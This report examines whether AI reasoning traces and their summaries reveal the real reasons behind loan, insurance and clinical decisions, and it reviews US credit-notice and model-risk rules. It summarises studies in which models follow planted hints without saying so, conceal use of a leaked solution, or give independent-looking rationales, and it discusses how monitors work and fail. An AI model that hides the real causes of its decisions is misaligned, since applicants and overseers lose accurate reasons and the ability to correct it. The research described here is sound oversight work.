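The newsletter Asimov's Addendum objects that developers pay for every token of reasoning but cannot read it. It adds that no tool exists to check how accurately a summary reflects the full trace. A bank can check a summary against the loan file and the answer, and may catch an invented payslip that way, but it cannot tell what the summary left out.

OpenAI's 2025 evaluations strengthen the critics' case. Monitors that saw only a model's actions and outputs, which are all that customers see, did far worse than monitors that read the traces. OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions about what they had done. Reading the new reasoning helped the monitors more than reading the new answer alone, and OpenAI concluded that models "are not forthcoming in their answers to the user". A bank employee who asks a model why it recommended refusing a loan sees only the answer.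 The evaluations dealt largely with cheating, bias and excessive agreement with users, so they do not measure how much a bank loses by not seeing the reasoning behind ordinary loan decisions.

Hiding the reasoning also limits comparisons between companies' models. The outside models in OpenAI's study were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model, all with full reasoning traces available. A bank comparing the monitorability of the leading closed models before choosing one would have to rely on what each provider published about its own.

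These complaints became harder to dismiss in 2026, after a series of cases in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) begins with those cases and argues that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that progress in AI capabilities must not come at the expense of scrutiny. The concern goes beyond hiding traces from customers, since a provider can monitor traces that it shows to nobody else. But the public then has to trust the provider's account of what it found.

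### Open release and confidential access

Asimov's Addendum proposes different levels of access. Companies that use AI in critical work would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators would get decision processes they could audit. How strong the providers' objections to this proposal are depends on who would read the traces and what would happen as a result.

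Distillation is a strong argument against open release. If OpenAI returned traces to every paying account, distillers could collect them through the same fraudulent accounts and resellers they already use for answers. Giving traces to all verified business customers would be safer, but traces could still leak or be stolen from any customer's systems.

The argument is much weaker against an auditor who reads traces under a confidentiality agreement on the provider's own computers. The auditor has no student model to train and takes no copies away. The ban on copying matters more than the number of traces, because even a small sample can be useful for training. The Shanghai researchers found a use for about 5,000 answers, and traces contain more to learn from than answers do. In 2025 Anthropic was willing to discuss access to raw reasoning with individual customers, which suggests that it did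 not consider every form of disclosure too dangerous.

Confidentiality is a weaker answer to the argument from monitorability, because the pressure to change traces comes from the consequences of what people find in them. Suppose a loan trace contains a remark that the applicant's surname suggests a foreign origin, then continues with the debt calculation. The remark may have had no effect on the result, but a lawyer for the applicant would quote it in a discrimination case. After a few such cases, banks would prefer models whose traces contained no such remarks, and a provider could satisfy them by training the model not to write them. The model might then stop mentioning surnames while they still affected its recommendations, which would make the traces less reliable as evidence even though they looked better for the bank.

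An auditor working in private could create the same pressure if a bad report led to lost customers or a fine. Providers face a similar problem in their own monitoring. Korbak and colleagues note that using traces to find and fix flaws in training may gradually favour models whose traces reveal less.

Auditors who compare a sample of traces with their summaries should do less harm than auditors who score traces on whether they contain objectionable remarks. Scoring gives the provider a reason to clean up the traces, whereas comparison gives it a reason to improve the summaries, which it can do without changing the model's reasoning.

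## How much a reasoning trace would explain

Even if the bank obtained the full trace of what the model wrote before recommending that it refuse the loan, it would not know whether that text contained the real reasons. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a trace states what actually produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) separates it from visibility, which means only that somebody can see the reasoning, and from monitorability. An unfaithful trace may still be monitorable if it contains enough clues for a reader to notice that something went wrong, but it would be a poor source for a letter explaining the refusal to the applicant.

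### Planting a hint

Nobody can directly observe a model's real reasons, so researchers supply one. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches for which the trace does so.

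Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a trace's length does not show that it is complete. Further reinforcement learning improved the rates a little and then stopped helping.

Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the hint was acknowledged in the traces for 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it was not consistently higher for larger models.

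The improvement since 2025 is smaller than it looks. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 39% in the first and 74.8% in the second, but Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The scoring method also makes a large difference. A second method applied to Young's traces gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and for Qwen3.5-27B the two methods gave 68% and 99%. A bank could use such figures to compare models within one study, but not to conclude that a given model states its reasons 70% of the time.

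How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint. They did so in 79.4% of cases when it was a stolen answer key, but in only 35.5% when it was a claim that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. Loan files often contain similar claims, such as a note that the bank refused the same applicant last year. Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young summarises, found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. A trace may therefore omit a good reason as well as a bad one.

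Despite these gaps, traces reveal much more than answers do. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched traces and answers separately for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where the model had followed it.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

A reader would have learned of the hint from the answer alone in about a third of cases, and from the trace in almost nine out of ten. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers. The word search is crude, because a trace can contain the word "professor" without showing that the hint determined the answer. Young's stricter scoring of nearly the same cases gave the 69.7% above.

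Outsiders cannot run this test on the closed models that a bank is likely to buy, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a related result about final messages. In some coding tasks, the solution had leaked into the files available to the model. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user. The sample was small, and coding is very different from lending, but the result fits Young's finding that answers omit a lot.

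The same document rates models for "unfaithful thinking", a term a bank could easily misread. Anthropic uses it for a trace that would surprise someone who had seen only the output, so a trace that gave the same wrong reasons as the answer could still score well.

### Influences that arrive in the documents

In Young's tests the hint was part of the question. An influence on a loan decision is more likely to come from the applicant's papers or from a credit report that the model requests through a tool. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They gave 15 open-weight models questions with two defensible sides, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with material that revealed which side the user preferred. Sometimes a short summary stated the preference, and sometimes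 the model had to infer it from e-mails, notes, browsing history or other raw material. The same text arrived either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call.

The researchers counted how many answers followed the preference, and how many of those came with a trace that recorded a decision to do so. From these they calculated

U = F × (1 − V),

where F is the share of all answers that followed the preference, V is the share of those answers whose traces recorded the decision, and U is the share of all answers that followed it with no such record. If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of their traces record the decision, then U is 20%.

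All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when it came from a tool result than from a user's message. The difference between messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model recorded the decision least often when a tool returned raw documents, which is the form in which much of a loan or claims file would reach a model. Telling models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between messages and tools for seven of them, though sometimes only because they recorded the decision less often for messages.

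The study gave models only two sides to choose from, so some answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence, and the traces would then have been right not to mention it. If models pay less attention to tool results than to messages, such coincidences could explain part of the gap. A political preference is also a different kind of influence from a line on a bank statement. Even so, Gema and colleagues give a bank good reason not to assume that the rates from simpler hint tests apply to its own files.

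Some evidence suggests that an influence can shape a model's decision before the model writes anything. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether it would use a planted hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that probes applied before the first word of the trace predicted this as well as a language model that read the whole trace. Anthropic found something similar in a few transcripts that its monitoring had flagged. Mythos 5.1 reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, but a tool that translates internal activity into words suggested that it had already decided. Anthropic chose those transcripts because they looked worrying and took most of them from an early version of the model, so they do not show how often this happens.

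Models can also give unfaithful reasoning when no hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' answers to ordinary questions. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. A lending model would show this pattern if it answered "yes" when asked whether an applicant met the bank's policy and "yes" again when asked whether the applicant failed to meet it. Reasoning models were more faithful than older models, but not entirely faithful.

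### Tasks that need written steps

Korbak and colleagues point out that faithfulness tests mostly use simple questions and do not separate a model's tendency to reason in writing from its need to do so. A model can copy a professor's answer, for example, without writing several pages of reasoning.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared tasks that need written reasoning with tasks that do not. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, with a clue to the answer. Every answer was a whole number, which made guessing impractical. Some of the 131 clues stated the number outright. Others required work. One gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002, and another hid it behind a brainteaser in an e-mail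 exchange.

METR also measured how often each model could solve a clue without writing anything down. It classed a clue as needing written reasoning if the model succeeded 1% of the time or less. Every model could solve the three hints that METR copied from Anthropic's earlier work this way at least 99% of the time, which probably explains much of the low faithfulness in Anthropic's results.

METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that needed written reasoning. The trace plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue in only three of them. In another test, OpenAI's o3 used the problem, the trace and the answer to classify whether a model had used a clue. It was right in 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without. Even when the clues needed no written reasoning, it detected 99% of them.

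That last result may not carry over to lending. In a hard mathematics problem, a correct answer without a valid derivation is easy to notice, but a loan refusal has no derivation to check in the same way, and most loan files contain something that could justify caution. METR also used what it calls a "rather unnatural" prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which they otherwise often ignored.

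False alarms would also be a problem at a bank's scale. Suppose an improper influence changed 1% of 20,000 loan recommendations and a monitor was as accurate as METR's. It would flag about 199 of the 200 affected files and about 750 of the 19,800 unaffected ones. Only about one flag in five would be correct, so the bank could use the flags to choose files for further checks but could not treat a flag alone as a finding of improper influence.

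OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the company's 2025 monitorability evaluations to a newer model. The score combines the share of affected cases that a monitor catches with the share of unaffected cases that it correctly clears, so a monitor cannot score well by flagging everything. At most trace lengths, monitors that read only the trace did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the gap arose because Astra produced shorter traces, some empty or nearly empty, and the gap narrowed when its traces were longer.

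OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks with its reasoning switched off than earlier models could. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the tasks a model can do this way may have become about ten times longer. Some problems that models had to reason through in writing in METR's 2025 study may no longer require it. A bank that upgrades its model might therefore find less of the reasoning in the traces, even though the loan files have not changed.

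Deliberately training models to write shorter traces, which cost less and arrive sooner, has mixed effects. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested whether a trace predicts the model's answers to related questions, and found that this kind of faithfulness mostly fell after the training. Monitors could still detect planted influences about as well as before. The loss of faithfulness matters more to a refused applicant. If the reason for refusal in the trace is debt payments above 40% of income, the applicant should be able to expect approval at 35%.

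*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) offers two simpler measures: whether a person can follow the trace, and whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models did well on both when tested on difficult benchmarks. But a loan trace could score perfectly on both even if the applicant's surname tipped the decision, because a person can work out that 46% is more than 40% without knowing the surname.

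### Loans, claims and diagnoses

Work in banks, insurers and hospitals mixes tasks that need written steps with judgements that do not. Adding up a year of debts from bank statements is a long calculation, so most models probably still have to write down intermediate results. A trace should therefore show a misread payslip or a debt counted twice.

A model doesn't need to calculate anything for a surname, an address or a style of writing to affect the outcome, and the effect could come through a choice that looks reasonable. The model might exclude a relative's transfer from one applicant's income but include a similar transfer for an applicant with a different surname. Each trace would record the choice and a sensible reason for it, but neither would show that the model had treated the two applicants differently. The bank could find this out only by comparing files, or by changing the surname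 and running the same file again.

In the insurer's case, the trace and the tool calls can show that the model searched the clinical notes and found four sessions of physiotherapy. If the policy requires six, anyone can see why the model refused the operation and check the reason. But if the policy requires "an adequate course of treatment", the model has to judge whether four sessions are enough. It may do that in one step, in which case the trace's explanation deserves no more trust than the traces in the hint tests.

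Clinical tasks vary in the same way. Calculating a dose from a patient's weight and kidney function takes several steps, but suggesting a clot in the lung from breathlessness and one blood result may be closer to recognition. OpenAI's tests include health questions in which a patient's opinion can shift the model's answer. Astra's answers shifted, but its traces gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in this test even when Astra wrote longer traces. But its final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, which is an exception to the rule that traces reveal more than answers.

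A patient who is short of breath might say that it feels like the clot a relative had. If the model suggests a clot because of the patient's guess but cites the blood results as its reason, the doctor may take the patient's worry and the model's suggestion as two independent signs of a clot. Reading the trace would make this mistake more likely, because the medical argument in it could be sound.

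Researchers who build medical AI often treat traces as explanations too. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 16 of 42 recent medical AI papers that used written reasoning presented it as a way to interpret the model, compared with about a quarter of papers across all fields. The medical sample is small, but hospitals might well find the same assumption in the products they buy.

### What a summary can lose

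A bank in 2026 would normally have at most a summary, which may misreport the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* lists the likely errors. A summary can drop expressions of doubt, changes of direction and corrections, make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, or add claims that the trace does not support. For example, the trace might describe a payslip as hard to read and the monthly income as "probably £2,900", while the summary gives £2,900 as fact. The paper does not measure how often such errors occur.

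*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared Claude's summaries with the full reasoning and found that the summaries were about a fifth as long. One summary, for a mathematics problem, covered only the closing remarks about how to format the answer. A bank that received a summary like that would have no record of how the model reached its answer. But one example does not show how often this happens, and mathematics problems may be easier or harder to summarise than loan files.

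Customers never see the full trace, so they cannot measure how often the summary fails to match it. They could run a summarising model on the public traces of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1, but the result would apply to that summariser and not to the one Anthropic or OpenAI uses. The providers have both the traces and the summaries, and could publish a comparison.

The losses also compound. If traces mention an improper influence in 70% of the cases where there was one, and summaries keep 80% of those mentions, a reader of the summaries would learn of the influence in 56% of those cases. The 80% is an assumption, and the real figure might be much higher or lower.

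### Useful evidence, unreliable reasons

A trace can help an investigator and still be an inaccurate statement of reasons. METR illustrates this with an invented trace about a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The trace attributes the calculation to a dream, then multiplies 8 by 2, adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this trace as faithful under its looser definition because it includes all the important steps. A monitor could easily tell that the model had used the clue, even though the trace gives a false account of where the answer came from.

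A legal duty to give reasons is closer to the stricter standard. A US creditor, for example, must state the main factors that actually caused a refusal. A refusal letter that took its reasons from an unfaithful trace would be wrong even if it quoted the trace exactly.

Traces are also better at raising suspicion than at removing it. A remark about the applicant's surname gives an investigator something to follow up, but the absence of such a remark proves much less. Let p be the share of refusals that the surname changed, and f the share of those refusals whose traces mention it. If traces never mention the surname when it had no effect, the probability that it changed a refusal whose trace is silent is

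p(1 − f) / (1 − pf).

Suppose the surname changed the outcome in one refusal in ten. If traces mention such an influence about 70% of the time, Young's overall rate, then a trace that doesn't mention the surname lowers the probability that it changed the outcome from 10% to about 3%. At the 25% that Anthropic measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the probability falls only to about 8%. In neither case could a bank assure a court that the surname played no part in a particular refusal.

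Traces are more dependable on points the bank can check against the file. If a trace records an income of £2,900 and the payslip shows £3,900, the bank has found an error. It can correct the figure and rerun the application to see whether the error probably caused the refusal.

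## US banks: reasons for refusing credit and files on models

A US bank that refuses a loan must give the applicant its actual reasons, whatever software it used to reach the decision. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B and its official commentary. Separate guidance from the federal banking agencies covers how banks test and document their models. Neither the notice rules nor the model guidance calls for a record of a model's intermediate steps. But the bank must still know what caused the refusal, and a reasoning trace might not show the cause.

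### From application to notice

An *adverse action notice* tells an applicant that a lender has refused credit or taken a similar step, such as turning down a request for a higher credit limit or closing one customer's account while leaving comparable accounts open. A refusal to refinance or extend a loan also counts if the customer applied in the way the lender prescribes, according to the commentary reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1002*.

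The duty can arise before the customer files a formal application. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on notices, discusses customers who ask what they might qualify for. A lender that evaluates their information and describes the loans on offer can treat the request as an inquiry. But if it tells them that it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy, it has refused credit and owes them a notice. The commentary makes no exception for software, so a bank's chat assistant could presumably trigger the duty in the same way, even if no employee saw the conversation.

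An application is complete once the bank has all the information it normally considers, and the bank then has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. A model can assess a loan file in minutes, which leaves most of that time to check a doubtful recommendation.

A bank may have to give reasons for a refusal even when documents are missing. If an applicant leaves out a payslip and the bank cannot decide without it, the bank may refuse the application as incomplete. But if the model recommends refusal based on the documents it has, and the bank accepts the recommendation, the bank must give the reasons for that decision and may not cite the missing payslip.

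The notice can either give the reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them, as the Federal Reserve Board (2011) explained when it revised the sample forms. An applicant who receives the second kind of notice has 60 days to ask, and the bank then has 30 days to answer. The statement of reasons could go out as late as 120 days after the application was complete. A bank that waited until then to work out its reasons might find that the provider had changed or withdrawn the model. The rules are looser for larger businesses, which the bank can notify orally and within a reasonable time.

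### What counts as a reason

A lender's reasons for refusing credit must be specific. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide for lenders from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the two explanations that Regulation B expressly rules out. A lender may not say merely that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. "Our AI system did not recommend approval" would almost certainly fail too, because it names the method but not the factor that counted against the applicant.

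The notice must also give the *principal reasons*, the factors that contributed most to the refusal. The CFPB sets no fixed number but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. A lender that uses a scoring system must include every factor that was a principal reason, even if there are more than four.

A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor hurt the application. Under the commentary, for example, it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". A valid notice can therefore be far shorter than even a brief reasoning summary.

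The reasons a bank gives for refusing credit must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". According to the commentary, a lender must give the age of the applicant's car as a reason if its scoring system relied on it, even if the applicant cannot see the connection with repaying a loan. If a language model marked an application down because of frequent cash withdrawals, the bank would have to name the withdrawals.

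How a lender identifies the principal reasons for a refusal depends on how it makes the decision. For scoring systems, the commentary describes comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for existing debt, where those applicants average 35, and 20 points for length of employment, where they average 25. The shortfalls are 25 and 5, so debt ranks first. A lender may instead compare the applicant with everyone who applied, or use any other method that gives substantially similar results. A language model that reads a file and recommends refusal awards no points, so the bank has to identify the reasons another way.

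Regulation B treats any system other than a statistically sound scoring system as *judgmental*, which probably includes a language model that weighs the whole file. Under the commentary, the reasons given for a decision made with a judgmental system must relate to the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". This fits a loan officer who reads the file and uses the model as an aid much better than one who merely approves its recommendations. In the second case, the bank could hardly satisfy the rule by giving reasons that the officer might have had. The safer reading is that the creditor considered everything the model considered.

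Many banks would combine a scoring formula with a language model, and the commentary has rules for mixed systems:

- If the applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score.
- If the applicant passes that stage and the bank refuses after a judgmental review, the reasons must come from the review, even if the formula used the same factors.
- If the score falls in a grey band and the bank refuses after a review, the reasons must come from both.

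A bank therefore has to record the stage at which each application failed. This would be difficult if the bank used a single request to have a model both score the file and recommend an outcome.

Some lenders also refuse credit automatically because of certain factors, such as a declared bankruptcy. When such a factor leads to a refusal, the lender must name it in the notice.

### Two notices for one refusal

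Suppose the applicant from the earlier example is American, earns $5,000 a month and receives another $900 from a relative. Monthly debt payments, including the new loan, would be $2,300. The bank's policy limits debt payments to 40% of income and does not count money from relatives. The payments would be 46% of the applicant's salary, so the bank refuses. If the bank had counted the relative's money, they would have been 39% of income, and the application would have passed.

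The bank could write:

> We are unable to approve your application because it does not meet our lending standards.

This is too vague. It relies on internal standards, which Regulation B rules out, and the applicant can't tell whether to pay off a credit card, correct a mistake or apply elsewhere. An adequate notice would be barely longer:

> We cannot approve your application because your debt payments are too high for your income and we do not accept transfers from a relative as income.

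The applicant can now act on the reasons. If the "relative" is a lodger who pays rent, the bank may have to count the money. The notice does not have to mention 46% or 40%, though both figures would help the applicant.

The bank can write either notice without a reasoning trace, because the salary, transfers and debts are in the file and the limit is in the policy. If ordinary software calculated the percentage and applied the limit, the bank also knows for certain why it refused.

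Suppose instead that a language model assessed the file and had some freedom to recommend exceptions. It usually recommends approval at 46% for applicants with steady jobs, but this time it recommended refusal because a note in the file showed that the bank had turned the same person down last year. The second notice would still be specific and consistent with the file, but it would omit the deciding factor. The bank cannot correct either notice until it knows about the note. A trace might mention the note, but models in Young's tests usually left out a similar kind of hint. Rerunning the application several times without the note would give stronger evidence of whether it changed the recommendation.

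Sometimes an accurate notice would show that the bank broke the law. If the applicant's surname led to the refusal, the bank has to reassess the application without it. Citing the debt payments instead does not solve the problem.

### The sample forms and the credit report

CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002* reproduces the ten sample forms that come with Regulation B. Forms C-1 to C-4 notify an applicant of adverse action, and C-5 explains the right to request reasons. Form C-1 has a checklist of common reasons, including excessive obligations in relation to income, and a space for others.

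A model can easily pick a box on the checklist, but the appendix warns lenders that ticking the closest reason is not enough if they used a different factor. In the example, the bank could tick the box about obligations but would have to write in the reason about the relative's transfers. A bank that let a model choose only from the printed list would leave out that second reason in every such case.

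The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires a lender to tell the applicant if it based the refusal "in whole or in part" on information from outside the application and its own files, most often a credit report. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four *key factors* that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries.

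The key factors explain the score and may have little to do with the refusal. High card balances and a recently opened account might have lowered our applicant's score, while the bank refused because of debt payments and uncounted income. The CFPB states that neither listing the key factors nor disclosing that the bank used a credit report satisfies the ECOA. If the report showed overdue debts and the bank refused for that reason, the notice must say so.

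A language model complicates the FCRA disclosure because the bank may not know whether the credit report influenced the outcome. Partial reliance on the report is enough to require the disclosure, so a cautious bank would make it whenever the model had received a report before recommending refusal. The bank would also have to watch for other outside sources. If the model could search the web and looked up the applicant's employer, the refusal might rest partly on information the bank never intended to use.

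When one website sends an application to several lenders, it may send the applicant a single notice for all of them, but the notice must show which reasons belong to which lender. A lender that supplied accurate information on time and had reasonable procedures to prevent errors is not liable for the website's mistakes. This protection would not cover a bank that passed on wrong reasons from its own model.

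### Twenty-five months of records

For consumer loans, a bank must keep the application, the information used to evaluate it, the notice and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. For most business loans, the period is 12 months. The bank must also keep any written complaint from the applicant alleging a violation. Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication for bank compliance staff, lists records of a bank's own fair-lending tests among those to keep.

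The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* lets banks replace paper records with copies from any accurate retrieval system. A lender with a computerised system can also regenerate a document when an examiner asks for it. This works for a standard letter that software fills in from stored data, but not for a language model's recommendation, so the bank has to save the original.

The retention rule does not require a bank to obtain a trace that the model provider never sent. If a loan officer read a reasoning summary before refusing the application, the summary was very likely part of the information used in the evaluation, and the bank should keep it. It is unclear whether the rule covers encrypted reasoning blocks. The bank has the block, and nobody there used it to evaluate the application, but the model may have used it if the software sent it back during the same application. Storing the block for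 25 months costs little and avoids a dispute over whether the rule covers it.

Twenty-five months may also be too short in practice. An applicant generally has five years to sue under the ECOA, so a bank that deletes its files after 25 months could be sued over a refusal it can no longer explain.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB once addressed AI directly in two circulars, which are statements to the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. One of them, Circular 2022-03, dealt with complex algorithms. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, a lender could not excuse a breach of the ECOA by arguing that its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand".

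Circular 2023-03 covered the sample forms and how specific a reason must be. For example, if an algorithm refused an applicant because of their profession, the CFPB thought that giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably not be specific enough.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), which supports lawyers who represent consumers, counts them among 67 documents that the bureau withdrew that day.

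The withdrawals removed the CFPB's explanation of the law but did not change the law. The ECOA and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and the commentary still requires those to be the actual reasons. None of these contains an exception for software that the lender does not understand. The warning against ticking the closest listed reason still applies, because it appears in the appendix to the regulation as well as in Circular 2023-03.

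Lenders and applicants have mainly lost detailed guidance. A bank could now argue more easily that a broad label such as "insufficient income" is specific enough for a decision based on the applicant's profession. The argument is weak because the label would not accurately describe the factor the model used, but no current CFPB document explicitly rules it out. The NCLC advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

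### The end of the effects test

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removed the *effects test* from Regulation B, effective 21 July. Under that test, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if a policy that looked neutral disproportionately harmed a protected group, such as applicants of one race. A model that was not given applicants' race but refused far more applications from mostly Black neighbourhoods could have failed the test.

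Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and the rule did not change the notice duty. The commentary in force in August 2026 still includes the 30-day deadline and the requirement to disclose the actual principal reasons. Its wording on the number of reasons is the same as in the CFPB's November 2025 text.

The rule may make some banks slower to notice that the reasons in their refusal notices are wrong. Comparing refusal rates between groups can show that a model's decisions depend on something other than the stated reasons. Banks that ran such comparisons mainly because of the effects test now have less reason to do so.

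The law firm Venable expected federal and state enforcement, supervision and private lawsuits to keep shaping what lenders do (*CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents*, 2025). In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations including that it failed to test its AI underwriting for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. The CFPB has since removed claims about unintended effects from Regulation B, which makes state cases like this one more important.

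### The bank's file on its models

A notice explains one decision, but bank supervisors also want to know whether the system behind that decision works. Since 2011, the main US text on this has been guidance on *model risk*, the danger of losses and bad decisions from models that are wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the original guidance, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017.

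The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve Board's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps the three parts of validation that the consultancy Protiviti (2026) identifies in SR 11-7.

*Conceptual soundness* concerns the model's design. The bank documents what the model is for, the assumptions and data behind it, and how the developers tested it, for instance on loans from a later period than those used to build it. Where a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance allows measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models. *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's results with what happened later. If the model predicted that 5% of a group of borrowers would default, the bank would check whether about 5% did. In *ongoing monitoring*, the bank checks whether the model performs worse as customers, products or the economy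 change.

Validation normally comes before a model's first use. The guidance also describes "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. Under the guidance, good practice includes an inventory of models and adequate documentation.

These principles also apply to models a bank buys. The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but they still say that sound practice includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance. A bank can meet much of this standard by testing the model, but what it learns about the design depends on the vendor and the contract.

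The new guidance is less strict than its predecessor. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that introduced it, states that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance. They can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from managing models poorly. The bulletin also rescinded the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

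Generative AI, which includes language models, is outside the scope of SR 26-2. According to Protiviti, the 2011 guidance had covered it only by implication. A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their own governance. In an ordinary loan process, the boundary falls in an awkward place:

| Part of the loan process | Does SR 26-2 cover it? | Why |
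|---|---|---|
| Statistical formula that estimates the risk of default | Yes | It turns data into a quantitative estimate |
| Check that debt payments are below 40% of income | No | It is simple arithmetic and a fixed rule |
| Language model that reads payslips | No | It is generative AI |
| Language model that recommends refusal | No | It is generative AI |

The exclusion is less complete than the table suggests, because the guidance counts the quality of inputs as part of a model's risk. If a language model passes an income figure to the formula, its reading errors become errors in the formula's inputs. A careful validator would therefore compare a few hundred of the language model's income figures with the payslips. If the language model instead recommends refusal itself, even this indirect check does not apply, although the model has more influence on the outcome and its reasons are harder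 to establish.

### What examiners ask instead

In April 2026 the agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. By June their examiners were raising the subject in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Reuters' anonymous sources said the regulators were trying to understand how banks use the technology and were not yet being prescriptive (The Financial Express, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*).

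The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The framework covers credit decisions among other uses, and the OCC says it applies more to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance already covers other models. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new expectations for banks and that they do not have to assess themselves against it.

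An examiner may ask what would happen if a system failed, how freely it can act and how much people oversee it, because the OCC ties the strength of a bank's controls to these factors rather than to the sophistication of the technology. A simple program that can move money may need closer control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same logic, a language model that recommends refusing credit should get more attention than one that summarises the loan file for an officer.

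The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the components of the OCC's framework in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Before deployment, a bank may document what the system is and is not meant to do, which data it can use, and when a person must review its output. Testing and validation may account for outputs that vary on the same input and for any ongoing vendor updates to the model. Monitoring may cover rare failures that cause serious harm as well as average performance. The bank may also consider how it retains the system's prompts, outputs and logs.

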